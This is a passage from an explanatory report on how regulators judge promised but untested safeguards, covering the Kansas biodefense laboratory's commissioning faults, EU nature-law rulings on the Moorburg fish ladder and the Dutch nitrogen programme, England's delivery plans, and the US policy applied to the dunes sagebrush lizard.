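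| Capability | At the opening, May 2023 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1, minimal hazard | Began the following month | Active |
| BSL-2, moderate hazard | Not active until February 2024 | Active |
| BSL-3, serious hazard | Not active | Not active; USDA expected approval in spring 2027 |
| BSL-4, dangerous hazard, with large livestock | Not active | Not active, with no date |
| Permission to house animals | None | None, with no date |

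Before a laboratory like this can open fully, engineers have to *commission* it, which means testing its systems and documenting that they work as intended. DHS declared the commissioning complete in July 2023. Outside reviewers hired by USDA found no major fault in the design or construction, but they found that some of the required commissioning work had never been done. They listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items. The agreement between DHS and USDA had never specified whether DHS's commissioning had to meet the standard for handling dangerous pathogens.

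USDA took over the building in February 2024 anyway, believing this was the quickest way to get the repairs done. By September 2025 its contractor had a list of 115 problems, many present in hundreds of places. Sixteen were serious enough to make the laboratory fail an inspection, including faults in the room seals, the air supply and the monitoring of air pressure. These are parts of the containment, which the 2012 assessment assumed would either work perfectly or fail completely. The inspector general put the cost to USDA at $78.4 million so far.

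The forecasts of when the laboratory would be fully operational were no better than the risk estimate. In 2020 USDA told Congress to expect full operation in fiscal year 2025. In the Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026), a Kansas senator recalled the agriculture secretary's later testimony that the laboratory would be significantly operational by the end of 2024. For now the staff mostly do lower-risk work, such as disease surveillance and developing vaccines from inactivated viruses, according to *Agricultural Biodefense Infrastructure Faces Delays in High-Risk Pathogen Research* (2026).

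The country's ability to respond to an outbreak is harder to judge. Retallick (2025) told Congress that the national network for animal disease testing includes 64 state laboratories. That is considerable capacity, but the number does not show how quickly the laboratories would notice an escape, and the 2012 committee doubted the assumption about detection speed.

None of this has released any foot-and-mouth virus, because the laboratory is not yet allowed to hold it. Anyone who wants to keep the most dangerous pathogens must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whose inspectors check both the commissioning report and the building. In effect, the government gave permission in stages. It let DHS build on the strength of an assessment that had failed its review, but it gives the building no credit for its containment until somebody has shown that it works. One weakness is that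 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, a USDA agency, helps run both the programme and the laboratory, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also inspects.

The delay also interrupts research. USDA stopped its research on Plum Island in 2025, keeping only the diagnostic work there, and does not expect to be able to handle the live virus in Kansas until two years later.

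## A fish ladder and a nitrogen programme in European nature law

The Kansas laboratory went ahead even though reviewers had found serious faults in both risk assessments. In the European Union, faults like those would be enough to stop a project that threatened a protected nature site. The Habitats Directive, a 1992 EU law, covers a network of these sites called Natura 2000. Under Article 6(3), an authority cannot rely on a safeguard while there is reasonable scientific doubt that it will work.

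### The rule of certainty

Kokott (2018), in *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu*, sets out the text of Article 6. Kokott is an advocate general, who advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules. An authority that receives an application for a power station or a pig farm goes through up to four steps:

1. It considers whether the project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, alone or together with other projects.
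2. If so, it assesses the effects against the site's conservation objectives.
3. It may approve the project only once it has made sure that the site's integrity will not suffer.
4. If it cannot approve the project that way, Article 6(4) leaves one exception. There must be no alternative and an overriding public interest, and the government must compensate for the damage.

The Court of Justice reads the third step strictly. On the date of the decision, no reasonable scientific doubt may remain that the site will not be harmed. Later evidence might support a new permit, but it cannot make the old one valid.

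An authority must consider the safeguards that form part of a project, as ELAW's *European Commission v. Federal Republic of Germany* explains. But it cannot give them the partial credit that a regulator might give the petrol tank switch. If the site is safe only when the safeguard works, and the authority is 80% sure it will work, the authority must refuse the project. This is still not a prohibition in the sense used here, because better evidence can change the decision.

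### The Moorburg fish ladder

Moorburg was a coal-fired power station in the port of Hamburg that drew cooling water from the river Elbe. Salmon, river lamprey and sea lamprey swim past it on their way from the North Sea to breed. The European Commission took Germany to court over the plant, and its announcement of the case, *Environment*, mentions some 30 Natura 2000 sites upstream. The water intake would kill some of the fish before they reached those sites.

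Hamburg approved the plant on 30 September 2008. The operator had promised to build a second fish ladder, a channel that lets fish swim around a dam, at the Geesthacht weir about 30 km away. The ladder was meant to make up for fish deaths at the intake by helping more fish reach their breeding grounds, and reach them faster. The operator also promised to keep fish away from the intake and to run the plant at lower power when the river was short of oxygen. The impact assessment concluded that the plant would not harm the protected sites, but it said that only several years of monitoring could confirm whether the ladder worked.

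The Dutch text of the judgment, Hof van Justitie's *Zaak C-142/16* (2017), sets out Germany's defence, which was reasonable. The permission was in effect staged. The permit did not allow continuous river cooling until monitoring had shown that the ladder worked, and the authority could reduce the water intake later if the fish needed it. The ladder opened in August 2010, and monitoring ran from 2011 to 2014. In January 2014 an expert report found that the plant killed few of the protected fish and that others were reaching the protected areas by the ladder. Normal water intake began only in March 2015, more than four years after the ladder opened.

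The Court ruled against Germany in April 2017. Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers, reprints the Court's reasons. The Court found that data from 2011 to 2014 could not show that there had been no reasonable doubt in 2008. It also found the monitoring inadequate, because some of the data might be irrelevant, having come from periods when the plant was not using continuous cooling, and because the monitors counted only the fish that climbed the ladder.

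Counting fish on the ladder overstates its benefit. Suppose 1,000 lampreys use the new ladder, but 950 of them would have passed the weir by the older one. The new ladder has then added only 50 fish. If the plant kills 100, the ladder has made up for half of the deaths, even though the number of fish counted on it is ten times the number killed. Even a much more lenient reviewer should have objected to this test.

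The complaint about continuous cooling is harder for the developer to answer. Monitoring may prove nothing while the plant is idle, but the plant cannot run without a permit. Hamburg could have avoided part of the problem by first approving a plant that used only a cooling tower, then considering river cooling once the fish ladder had a track record. Because the second decision would have had its own date, the evidence from the ladder would have counted. The Commission had complained that Germany never assessed other ways of cooling the plant.

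According to a newspaper commentary summarised in Clean Energy Wire's *The end of a black smoker* (2017), the ruling would force the plant to rely on its cooling tower, making it dirtier and less efficient. Article 6(3) does not allow an authority to weigh cleaner air against fish deaths. The plant later closed for a different reason. Clean Energy Wire's *Shutdown complete* reports that it shut for good on 7 July 2021 after winning a tender that paid coal plants to close early.

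### The Dutch nitrogen programme

The Netherlands took a similar risk with a large part of its economy. In *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, a presentation from the Dutch Council of State, Uylenburg puts the country's nitrogen emissions at about four times the EU average. Most of it is ammonia from manure, and the rest comes from traffic and industry. When nitrogen settles on a bog or heath, it acidifies and fertilises the soil, and plants that need poor soil die out. Of about 160 Dutch Natura 2000 sites, 118 were receiving more nitrogen than they could tolerate, so almost any new farm or road nearby risked failing Article 6(3).

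In July 2015 the government introduced a six-year programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof or PAS, to restore these sites and make room for new development. The government planned cleaner barns, better ways of spreading manure, changes in animal feed, and repairs to the sites, such as restoring their water supply. It also expected some emissions to fall without the programme. Officials calculated how much less nitrogen would land on each site and made part of that future reduction available to new projects. A single assessment covered the whole programme, so a farmer whose project fitted within the amount available did not need a separate one.

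The amounts of nitrogen from any one project are small. Dutch rules measure nitrogen in moles (mol) per hectare per year, and a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams.

| Nitrogen a project adds to a site, per hectare per year | What the programme required |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol (0.7 grams) | Nothing |
| From 0.05 to 1 mol (14 grams) | No permit, but sometimes a notification |
| More than 1 mol | A permit, which could rely on the programme's assessment |

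The planners did leave a margin. They calculated that the programme would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but counted only 6.4. In the first three years, livestock farms could use no more than 60% of the room available to them. The government would also monitor the results and could tighten the measures or reduce the room if nitrogen declined too slowly.

The main weakness was that projects could start before the nitrogen cuts took effect. Suppose a farm adds 3 mol of nitrogen a year to a hectare of bog from the start of 2016, and new barn rules remove 4 mol a year from the start of 2020. By the end of 2019 the bog has received 12 mol more than it would have without either. This excess then shrinks by 1 mol a year, so it is not gone until the end of 2031. If the barn rules remove only 3 mol a year, the excess stays at 12 mol.

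### The rulings of 2018 and 2019

In December 2015 the province of North Brabant used the programme to grant permits to six farms near two raised bogs, the Groote Peel and the Deurnsche Peel & Mariapeel. One permit would have allowed a farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs to add up to 2.99 mol, or 42 grams, of nitrogen per hectare per year. A local environmental group appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases. An expert report had found it uncertain which measures the government would carry out, when, and what they would achieve. The Council asked the Court of Justice whether the programme could still count those measures.

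On 7 November 2018 the Court accepted that a government may assess many projects together, which can reveal their combined effects better than separate assessments. But a joint assessment must meet the same standard as one for a single project. According to Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*, the assessment may not take measures into account "if the expected benefits of those measures are not certain at the time".

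The Council of State applied that answer on 29 May 2019. Its ruling, Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), found several faults in the programme:

- **Work not done.** The government had not yet carried out some of the habitat repairs, and some of the emission rules were not in force.
- **Uncertain location.** Nobody could predict with enough certainty how much less nitrogen would land on each of the small hexagons into which the official model divides the map. The margin on the ammonia figure did not solve this, because a national surplus does not guarantee a reduction at any particular bog.
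- **Room handed out early.** Authorities could allocate a future reduction to new projects before it had appeared.
- **Double counting.** The directive already obliges governments to maintain protected sites and stop them from deteriorating. A government cannot use the measures it needs for that duty to offset the harm from new projects as well.

When the Council referred the case in 2017, it was more open to the programme and thought it possible to set all the good effects against all the bad ones. It changed its position because of the Court's answer. Uylenburg calls the answers "not surprising, but strict" and explains that an authority may count a measure only if it has already been carried out, unless it is a technical measure that belongs to the project itself. The benefits must also have appeared already or be quantifiable with scientific certainty, and they must come before the project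 does any harm.

The ruling matters outside the Netherlands too. Kokott cites an estimate that 73% of Natura 2000 sites in the EU were receiving too much nitrogen in 2010. Kokott (2026), in *An Taisce*, also reports that when the Commission allowed Irish farmers to spread extra manure in 2022, it noted that Ireland still had to comply with the 2018 judgment.

### Stalled projects and farms without permits

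Dutch authorities stopped issuing permits under the programme at noon on 23 May 2019, six days before the ruling. The agriculture minister's letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019), adds that farmers would now also need a permit to graze cattle and spread manure, because their exemption was no longer valid. About 18,000 building and infrastructure projects stalled, according to a widely reported estimate.

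Schouten (2019), the minister, told parliament in July that the ruling affected activities whose permits were not yet final. A large farm with a final permit could therefore keep it. Smaller emitters that had only sent in a notification, as the rules then required, had no permit, and Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019) confirms that their exemption was no longer valid. About 2,500 businesses, most of them farms, were in this position. The government promised to legalise them by February 2025, missed the deadline and extended it by three years.

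Until December 2024, a company could often avoid needing a new permit by offsetting its new emissions against unused room in its old one. The Council of State then ruled that this too requires a permit. The following month, in a case Greenpeace brought against the Dutch state, the District Court of The Hague ordered the government to bring nitrogen deposition down to a tolerable level on half of the nitrogen-sensitive area in protected sites by the end of 2030, or pay a penalty of €10 million. Houthoff's *District Court of The Hague orders Dutch State to make significant nitrogen*, a law firm's account, reports that the state had reduced deposition by only about 5 to 7 mol per hectare between 2019 and 2022. According to Uylenburg's presentation, the old programme was supposed to make a difference of about 50 mol by 2020. The two figures cover different years and measures, but the gap gives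 some idea of how risky it was to allow new emissions on the basis of reductions that had not yet happened.

In June 2026 the cabinet agreed on a new €20 billion package to end the deadlock, with kilometre-wide zones around 15 vulnerable areas (Pascoe, 2026, *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*). Farmers' groups called it devastating, while business and environmental groups welcomed it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch farmers denounce sweeping nitrogen emissions cuts*). The farmers proposed zones of 250 metres instead of 500 or 1,000. The agriculture minister rejected their plan because it would lead to legal challenges (Darroch, 2026, *Van Essen dismisses farmers’ alternative nitrogen emissions plan*).

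The government sent its bill to parliament on 3 November. *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by 2035 farms would have to cut their emissions by 42 to 46% from the 2019 level, and industry and transport by 50%. These targets would replace the current ones, which the court in The Hague had just enforced. *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) reports that from 1 July 2027 officials would also stop attributing nitrogen below a minimum amount to individual projects.

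The new package again depends on measures that have not happened yet. The government's environmental assessment agency (PBL) thinks the farm target is within reach if far-reaching reforms succeed, but some farms will not be able to afford the changes (*Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik*, 2026). The government plans to cut all farmers' production rights if the targets are missed in 2035. Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers see a prospect of permits, while Nieuws.nl's *PBL* (2026) reports that nitrogen will continue to complicate them. Under the 2018 judgment, a cut due in 2035 cannot support a permit in 2027 unless its benefits are already certain.

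### The case for and against demanding proof first

Critics of the rule say that it blocks useful projects over tiny amounts of pollution. Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea, relied on a general exemption for nitrogen from construction work. The Council of State struck down the exemption in November 2022, and Porthos could not proceed until the Council accepted a separate assessment of the project's effects in August 2023. The ruling caused a costly delay to a project meant to reduce emissions, but the later approval shows that a developer can meet the standard with evidence about its own project.

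Critics also say the rule discourages new safeguards. A company has little reason to invent a cleaner barn if farmers get no credit for it until it has a long record, and the barn cannot build up that record until farmers install it. This is a real problem, but an unproven barn may also pollute more than expected. In September 2022 the Council of State refused to rely on the official emission figures for some low-emission barns, because research suggested that they released more ammonia than the figures implied.

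Supporters reply that the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it profits from the project and is best placed to test the safeguard. At Moorburg the ladder was running less than two years after the permit, so the operator could have built and studied it first. The Court of Justice argues that a less strict test would not protect the sites as effectively. Another argument is that the Dutch programme gave developers their benefit immediately but left much of the work of reducing nitrogen for later, and the permits gave nobody an incentive to do that work quickly.

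This reply works well for a fish ladder and less well for the nitrogen programme. A farmer can test a barn but cannot prove that thousands of other farmers will reduce their emissions. The government promised those reductions, and when the programme failed in court, many of the people who lost their legal protection were small emitters who had followed the rules. Stopping the permits did not restore the bogs either. Article 6(3) can prevent new harm, but other parts of the directive have to deal with the nitrogen that existing farms, roads and factories already produce.

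### England's environmental delivery plans

England kept the test in Article 6(3) when the United Kingdom left the EU, and the Dutch judgment soon affected English housebuilding. Natural England, the government's nature adviser, told councils near polluted rivers and wetlands not to approve new homes unless something offset the extra nutrients in their sewage. The advice eventually covered 74 planning authorities. The Home Builders Federation, an industry lobby group, estimated that the advice was delaying about 160,000 homes.

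The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law that December, gives developers another option. Natural England draws up an *environmental delivery plan* to address a particular kind of harm, such as nutrient pollution, in a given area. The plan lists the conservation measures, their cost and the amount of development they can support. Once the government has approved the plan, a developer can pay a levy instead of dealing with that harm separately, and Natural England uses the money to carry out the measures.

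| | Article 6(3) | Environmental delivery plan |
|---|---|---|
| Test | No reasonable scientific doubt that the site will escape harm | The measures will materially outweigh the harm to each protected feature |
| When the benefit must arrive | Before the harm | By the end of the plan, at most ten years after it starts |
| Who arranges the safeguard | Usually the developer | Natural England, with the developer's money |
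| Where the benefit must fall | At the affected site | In some cases at another site with the same feature |

The government can therefore give credit for measures that nobody has carried out yet, which brings England closer to the looser American policy on conservation promises. Supporters argue that pooled money can pay for a large wetland where separate developers would each have built a pond. The plans may also make it more likely that promised measures are carried out. Researchers found only about half of the promised wildlife features on new English estates, and a public body with a dedicated budget might do better than the builders.

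The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, advised in May 2025 that the bill would weaken existing protection. In the version it reviewed, the measures only had to be likely to outweigh the harm. The government then replaced this test with the stricter one in the table, but a minister still has to apply it to a forecast.

The ten-year limit also leaves open what counts as an improvement. In the earlier example of the farm and the bog, the bog receives less nitrogen each year from the fifth year onwards, but after ten years it has accumulated 6 mol more than it would have without the farm and the barn rules. Whether the plan has worked depends on whether the plants respond to the yearly amount or the total. Natural England can use back-up measures if the first ones fall short, but by then people may already be living in the new homes.

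## Promised conservation and the dunes sagebrush lizard

England's delivery plans let developers build based on conservation work that has not yet been done. American wildlife agencies have judged such promises under a written policy since 2003. In 2012 they used it to decide whether to protect the dunes sagebrush lizard, a small lizard that lives in the country's largest oil-producing region.

When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists a species as endangered, the Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to harm or kill the animals, and federal agencies must make sure their own actions do not threaten the species' survival. Companies and landowners who want to avoid these restrictions can promise to protect the species voluntarily before the Service decides whether to list it. The Service must judge how close the species is to extinction without considering what a listing would cost companies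 and landowners, so a promise counts only if it improves the species' outlook. If the Service credits the promise and leaves the species off the list, drilling and building continue without the Act's restrictions, much as if the Service had granted a permit.

### The policy of 2003

In the late 1990s, federal courts overturned two decisions to rely on new state plans instead of listing a species. According to E&E News (2012), a court in Oregon rejected the use of a voluntary plan for the coho salmon, and a court in Texas found that a plan for the Barton Springs salamander included no tangible steps against the immediate threat.

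The Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service drafted common criteria in 2000 and adopted them in 2003 as the *Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts When Making Listing Decisions*, or PECE. The policy covers formal conservation efforts that have not yet been carried out or whose effectiveness is not yet known. Its Federal Register text lists nine factors for certainty of implementation and six for certainty of effectiveness. The table combines some of these factors.

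| Certainty of | Subject | What the agencies look for |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Money and staff | Named people and resources, and a high level of certainty that the funding will come |
| Implementation | Authority | Parties with the legal power to act and a commitment to go ahead |
| Implementation | Legal mechanisms | Any necessary laws and regulations in place, and no procedure that blocks the work |
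| Implementation | Permissions | A high level of certainty of getting permits and landowners' consent |
| Implementation | Volunteers | A high level of certainty that enough people will take part |
| Implementation | Schedule | Dates for each stage, in a plan that all parties have approved |
| Effectiveness | Threats | A description of each threat and how the effort reduces it |
| Effectiveness | Objectives | Explicit goals, with dates |
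| Effectiveness | Steps | The necessary work, in detail |
| Effectiveness | Performance | Measurable and scientifically valid standards of success |
| Effectiveness | Monitoring | Reports on both the work and its results |
| Effectiveness | Adjustment | A way to change the measures as people learn more |

The agencies judge each measure in a plan separately, because the measures may differ greatly in quality. A measure that is not certain enough to happen and to work cannot help keep the species off the list, however good the rest of the plan is. The policy gives the example of a state programme that already pays for fences to keep livestock away from rivers. Since the programme is running, the agencies need only judge its effect, by looking at how many landowners have joined, how long they have committed for and whether the fences reduce the threat.

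Judging the factors one at a time can make a promise look more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose the money, the permissions and the volunteers each have an independent 90% chance of being secured. The chance of securing all three is only 73%. If the measure itself has a 90% chance of working, the chance of any benefit falls to 66%, even though a reviewer could reasonably have called each part likely.

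A more serious gap is that none of the six effectiveness factors requires a trial of the measure. They describe a good plan, so a detailed, well-monitored plan could satisfy all six even if nobody has ever made the measure work. The agencies say that the factors are not comprehensive and that they will take gaps in knowledge into account, but the policy leaves it to them to decide whether to insist on tests.

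The policy also warns that last-minute agreements, written just before or after the Service proposes a listing, "often have little chance of affecting the outcome". They leave less time to show that the parties will carry them out, and the Act's deadlines prevent the agencies from waiting for results. If the agencies credit an effort, they commit to tracking it. They must reconsider the species' status if the parties miss the schedule, fail to meet the objectives or do not respond to a growing threat.

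### The lizard and the agreements of 2012

The dunes sagebrush lizard is about 2.5 inches long and lives only in the sand dunes of south-eastern New Mexico and western Texas. It depends on shinnery oak, a low tree that grows mostly underground and holds the dunes together, and it breeds only in the hollows that wind scoops out of the sand. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Status for the Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2024) reports that oil companies flatten dunes to make roads and well pads (the cleared areas around wells), and that the lizards avoid crossing the roads. Lizards become much scarcer where there are 13 or more pads per square mile. Flattened dunes can take centuries or millennia to form again.

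In December 2010 the Service proposed to list the lizard as endangered. New Mexico's conservation agreements were already two years old. They covered federal, state and private land, and participants agreed to stay out of the dunes and stop spraying the oak with herbicide. Texas had no equivalent, although nearly all the lizard's habitat there is privately owned. In 2011 the state's Comptroller of Public Accounts, who manages its finances, brought together a group to write one. The group finished the Texas Conservation Plan in 2012, so it was the kind of last-minute agreement the policy warned about.

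Under the Texas plan, oil companies and ranchers were to avoid the lizard's habitat where they could and make up for any damage by restoring or improving habitat. In return, the Service assured them that it would not impose further restrictions if it listed the lizard.

In June 2012 the Service dropped its proposal. According to Hispanic Business' *Fish and Wildlife Won't List Lizard* (2012), the agreements in the two states covered 650,000 acres, or 88% of the lizard's habitat, and the interior secretary called the effort a template for the rest of the country. In its *Withdrawal of the Proposed Rule To List Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2012), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service responded to commenters who had objected that the Texas plan was not reasonably certain to happen or to work. It said it had examined both states' agreements under PECE and found them certain enough. All of the agreements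 steered development away from the dunes and included detailed monitoring. But the Service also acknowledged that it had no long-term data to show whether the number of lizards was rising or falling, which made success hard to define. In its announcement, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2012) promised to monitor the measures closely and noted that it could reconsider.

Defenders of Wildlife and the Center for Biological Diversity sued, arguing that the Texas plan was too vague about what each participant would do and that confidentiality rules made it hard for the Service to check. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the withdrawal. The judges asked only whether the Service had applied its policy reasonably to the evidence it had in 2012. Courts had given the Atomic Energy Commission similar latitude over emergency cooling.

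### What happened to the Texas plan

Two years after the ruling, the Comptroller stopped running the plan. The office had concluded that the plan was not meeting its goals and had sent the Service a replacement, which the Service did not approve. In 2020 the Service revised the original plan and transferred it to a private body, the American Conservation Foundation. Only 8 of the 29 participants wanted to stay, and the enrolled area fell 76%, from 297,004 acres to 70,397.

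Later enrollment figures overstate how much lizard habitat was protected. By the end of 2023, seven participants had enrolled 334,323 acres, more than in 2012, but only 15% of that land was lizard habitat. The share was about 8% in a separate Texas agreement, which mining companies led and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service approved in 2021. The same acre can also count twice, because in Texas one person may own the surface and another the oil beneath it. If the rancher joins and the oil company does not, the total includes the land even though the company can still drill there. The Service acknowledged that it did not know where all the conservation work was taking place or how much of it participants had done.

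Voluntary participation was the factor that failed most clearly. The Service needed a high level of certainty that enough people would join, and it had their signatures in 2012. It also needed them to stay, but its decision to drop the proposed listing probably weakened their reason to do so. Suppose a listing would cost an oil company $1 million in restrictions. Membership of the plan costs $100,000 and would protect the company from most of those restrictions. If the company sees a 50% chance of a listing, membership is worth about $500,000. Once the Service drops the proposal, the company may put the chance at 5%. Membership is then worth about $50,000, and leaving saves money. The upheaval of 2018 to 2020 may also have driven participants away.

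The plan's certainty of effectiveness was also weak. Companies could build in the dunes if they made up for the damage elsewhere, and between 2012 and 2018 activity under the plan damaged 4,564 acres of habitat. One approved way to make up for damage was removing mesquite, a shrub that invades the dunes, but this turned out to do the lizard little good. By the policy's standards, describing how mesquite harms the lizard and scheduling its removal could have been enough to earn credit. A few years of trials on test plots could have revealed the problem before companies began clearing mesquite to make up for damaging dunes.

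A new threat appeared in early 2017, when the first mine for fracking sand opened in the lizard's Texas range. Oil companies pump this sand into wells to hold open the cracks that fracking makes in the rock. By the end of 2018, 17 facilities had registered. These mines remove the dunes altogether. The Texas plan had covered oil and gas, farming and ranching, but not sand mining, so even perfect compliance by its members would not have stopped the mines.

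New Mexico implemented its agreements better. They came to cover around 85% of the lizard's range in the state, much of it federal land where the Bureau of Land Management controls the leases. Between 2008 and 2020 the bureau restored 3,500 acres of abandoned well pads and roads. But the agreements kept development only 30 metres from the dunes, which was too weak a limit to protect the lizard. Companies that complied still built close by and fragmented the habitat, and the lizard continued to decline.

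### The 2024 listing and its reversal

The Service listed the lizard as endangered in May 2024. Some commenters complained that it had not applied PECE this time. The Service replied that the policy was for untested efforts, and that these efforts now had a record to judge. It estimated that the lizard was functionally extinct (too few and too isolated to recover) across 47% of its range, and that only 6% of the range was in good condition.

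That finding does not prove that the agreements caused the decline or even that conditions became much worse after 2012. In 2012 the Service thought oil and gas development had not broken up more than half of the range. In 2024 it found that about half of the dunes were still minimally disturbed. The two figures come from different maps and measure different things, so they cannot establish a trend. Much of the damage dated from a century of drilling and from herbicide spraying in the 1980s and 1990s. The Service had also learned more from new maps and research about how badly the lizards fare in broken-up habitat.

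The Service also could not check its conclusion against a reliable count of lizards, because nobody had one for the whole range. For New Mexico, one population model put the chance of the lizard dying out in each area below 1%, while another put it above 50%. The Service therefore relied on the condition of the habitat, which it could measure the same way in both states.

Texas sued in September 2024, arguing that the Service had not used the best available data. Under a new administration, the federal government stopped defending the listing. In a June 2026 court filing, the Justice Department said the Service had made a "serious and fundamental" error by assuming that nobody could restore the habitat and discounting experiments that "showed promise". The Service also agreed to make a new decision within two years (Stempel, 2026, *U.S. revokes endangered species listing for Permian Basin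 lizard*). A judge approved the settlement on 21 July (Stevenson, 2026, *Judge approves agreement to remove ESA protections for Texas lizard*), which cancelled the 2024 listing (Runnels, 2026, *Texas lizard’s U.S. endangered status ends amid Paxton lawsuit*).

When the Service considered restoration in 2024, it acknowledged that clearing old well pads helps lizards move between dunes, but found that nobody had managed to recreate lost dunes. Commenters had sent it two studies. One was deliberately conducted away from sand dunes. The other was a one-year laboratory experiment with oak from Oklahoma, in which few of the underground stems survived. The Justice Department may be right that the Service went too far in calling the loss "effectively permanent", since a successful experiment would be evidence against that. But a promising experiment is only an early step from an idea to a record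 of success, and it falls far short of the high level of certainty that PECE calls for.

The settlement gives restoration no formal credit, but in practice the lizard has no federal protection while the Service reconsiders, and a new listing in 2028 would not bring back dunes that companies flatten in 2027. The Center for Biological Diversity, which had campaigned for the listing since 2002, appealed on 14 August. Its *Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico* (2026) argues that the judge approved the deal without any meaningful examination of the government's claims. The Center is a party to the dispute, but its procedural complaint has some force because the court refused in 2025 to let it join the case, on the grounds that the government would defend the listing.

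### The policy or its use?

The way the Service applied the policy is mostly to blame for the 2012 decision. The Texas plan was new, depended on volunteers, and was written under threat of a listing, all of which were reasons for caution under the policy. New Mexico's agreements had at least been running for three years. Judging each effort separately should have exposed this difference, and the Service could have credited New Mexico's measures while giving Texas little or no credit. The lizard might still not have qualified for listing, because most of its habitat is in New Mexico.

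But a more careful reviewer would still have had to work around two gaps in the policy. It does not require trials, and it sets no deadline for the agencies to act when a promise fails. By 2018 the plan was missing its objectives and the sand mines had arrived, and either was a reason to reconsider. The Service tried to rescue the plan but did not propose a new listing until July 2023, after another petition and another lawsuit from the Center for Biological Diversity. Adult lizards mostly live two to four years, so at least one whole generation passed in the meantime.

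The best argument for crediting voluntary agreements is that listing a species can also harm wildlife. An agency from Texas or New Mexico warned the Service in 2023 that listing the lizard would discourage landowners from helping in future. This concern has some merit, since most of the Texas habitat is private and the Service needs owners to let its biologists in. The Act offers a compromise for a *threatened* species, one likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Service can list the species but write a special rule that exempts people who follow an approved plan. Companies would have a continuing reason to take part, because they would lose the exemption if they left the plan. The Service could not simply choose this option for the lizard in 2024, because it had concluded that the lizard was already in danger of extinction, and it may not pick a category just because the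 rules that come with it are more convenient.

### Unfinished safeguards in environmental reviews

PECE applies only to decisions about listing species. Many other promised safeguards appear in the impact statements that federal agencies write under the National Environmental Policy Act. The leading case concerned a planned ski resort on national forest land above the Methow Valley in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local mule deer herd could shrink by more than half. Some of the safeguards for the deer and air quality depended on state and local governments, which had not decided what to do. An appeals court held that the Forest Service could not go ahead without a complete plan for these safeguards.

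In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency must discuss possible safeguards in enough detail for readers to judge the environmental effects fairly. But because the Act does not dictate the result, the agency need not have a finished plan or adopt any safeguard. The Court also thought it would make little sense to stop the Forest Service from acting until other governments had decided what to do.

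This is more defensible than it may sound, because discussing a safeguard is different from giving it credit. An honest statement can report that the herd may halve and that fences and feeding stations might help, and let the reader see how uncertain that is. The danger is that officials will treat possible safeguards as if they had already reduced the harm. A reader can guard against this by looking for an estimate of what happens without the safeguards. The D.C. Circuit later required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to provide such an estimate for the case in which no waste repository is built.

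California's own environmental law is stricter. It requires agencies to adopt feasible safeguards against significant harm, and generally to work out the details before approving a project. Under the state's guidelines, an agency may leave the details until later only if settling them earlier is impractical or infeasible. Even then, it must commit to the safeguard, adopt specific performance standards, and identify the kinds of action that could feasibly meet them. For the petrol depot, a promise to study overfill protection and report back within a year would fail this test, but a condition could pass if it barred petrol from each tank until an automatic valve had stopped the flow in time, and gave a choice of three known valve designs.

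The city of Richmond broke California's rule when it approved a Chevron refinery project on condition that Chevron would later produce a plan to prevent any net increase in greenhouse gases. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010), a state appeals court found that the city had only a general goal and a few sketchy measures, and had not shown that the measures could achieve the goal. The Texas lizard plan would have been stronger with the kind of standard California requires, such as a minimum area of actual habitat that had to stay enrolled. Under California's rule, a reviewer must still judge whether the proposed actions can meet the standard, and somebody has to check afterwards that they did.

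In January 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the national law, issued guidance that dealt mainly with checking whether agencies carry out the safeguards they promise. An agency may count those safeguards when it finds that a project will have no significant impact and so needs no full statement. The project then avoids closer study because of measures that may never be put in place. The council warned that failing to carry out and monitor them could undermine the integrity of the review.

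The council advised agencies to promise only safeguards that they had the legal authority to require and could expect to fund. They should write the safeguards into permits or contracts, monitor whether people carried them out and whether they worked, and publish the results. If a safeguard failed while the agency still had decisions to make about the project, the agency should consider a further review. PECE also covers whether safeguards will be carried out and whether they will work, but the council put more emphasis on what happens after the decision. Figures on how often American agencies keep such promises are scarce. The survey of new English housing estates suggests that the council was right to worry, though the survey covers another country and a different kind of permission.

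The guidance was never binding, and agencies now have little reason to consult it, whatever its formal status. It explained how to follow the council's regulations under the Act, which the council moved to rescind in February 2025 at President Trump's direction. The repeal took effect that April. Agencies can still use promised safeguards to avoid a full statement, but whether anyone later checks on those safeguards now depends largely on each agency's own procedures and the conditions it writes into a permit.

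## Medicines approved on promised studies and safety programmes

American environmental law leaves much of the checking of promised safeguards to the agency that accepted them. Drug law is stricter, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, can require a company to report back and can take a drug off the market. Under *accelerated approval*, a company may sell a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients, but must run a study to find out. A *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (REMS) is for a drug that works but is dangerous, and requires the company to run a safety programme, such as training doctors or restricting supply. The programme is often untested when the FDA accepts it.

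### Selling a drug before its benefit is known

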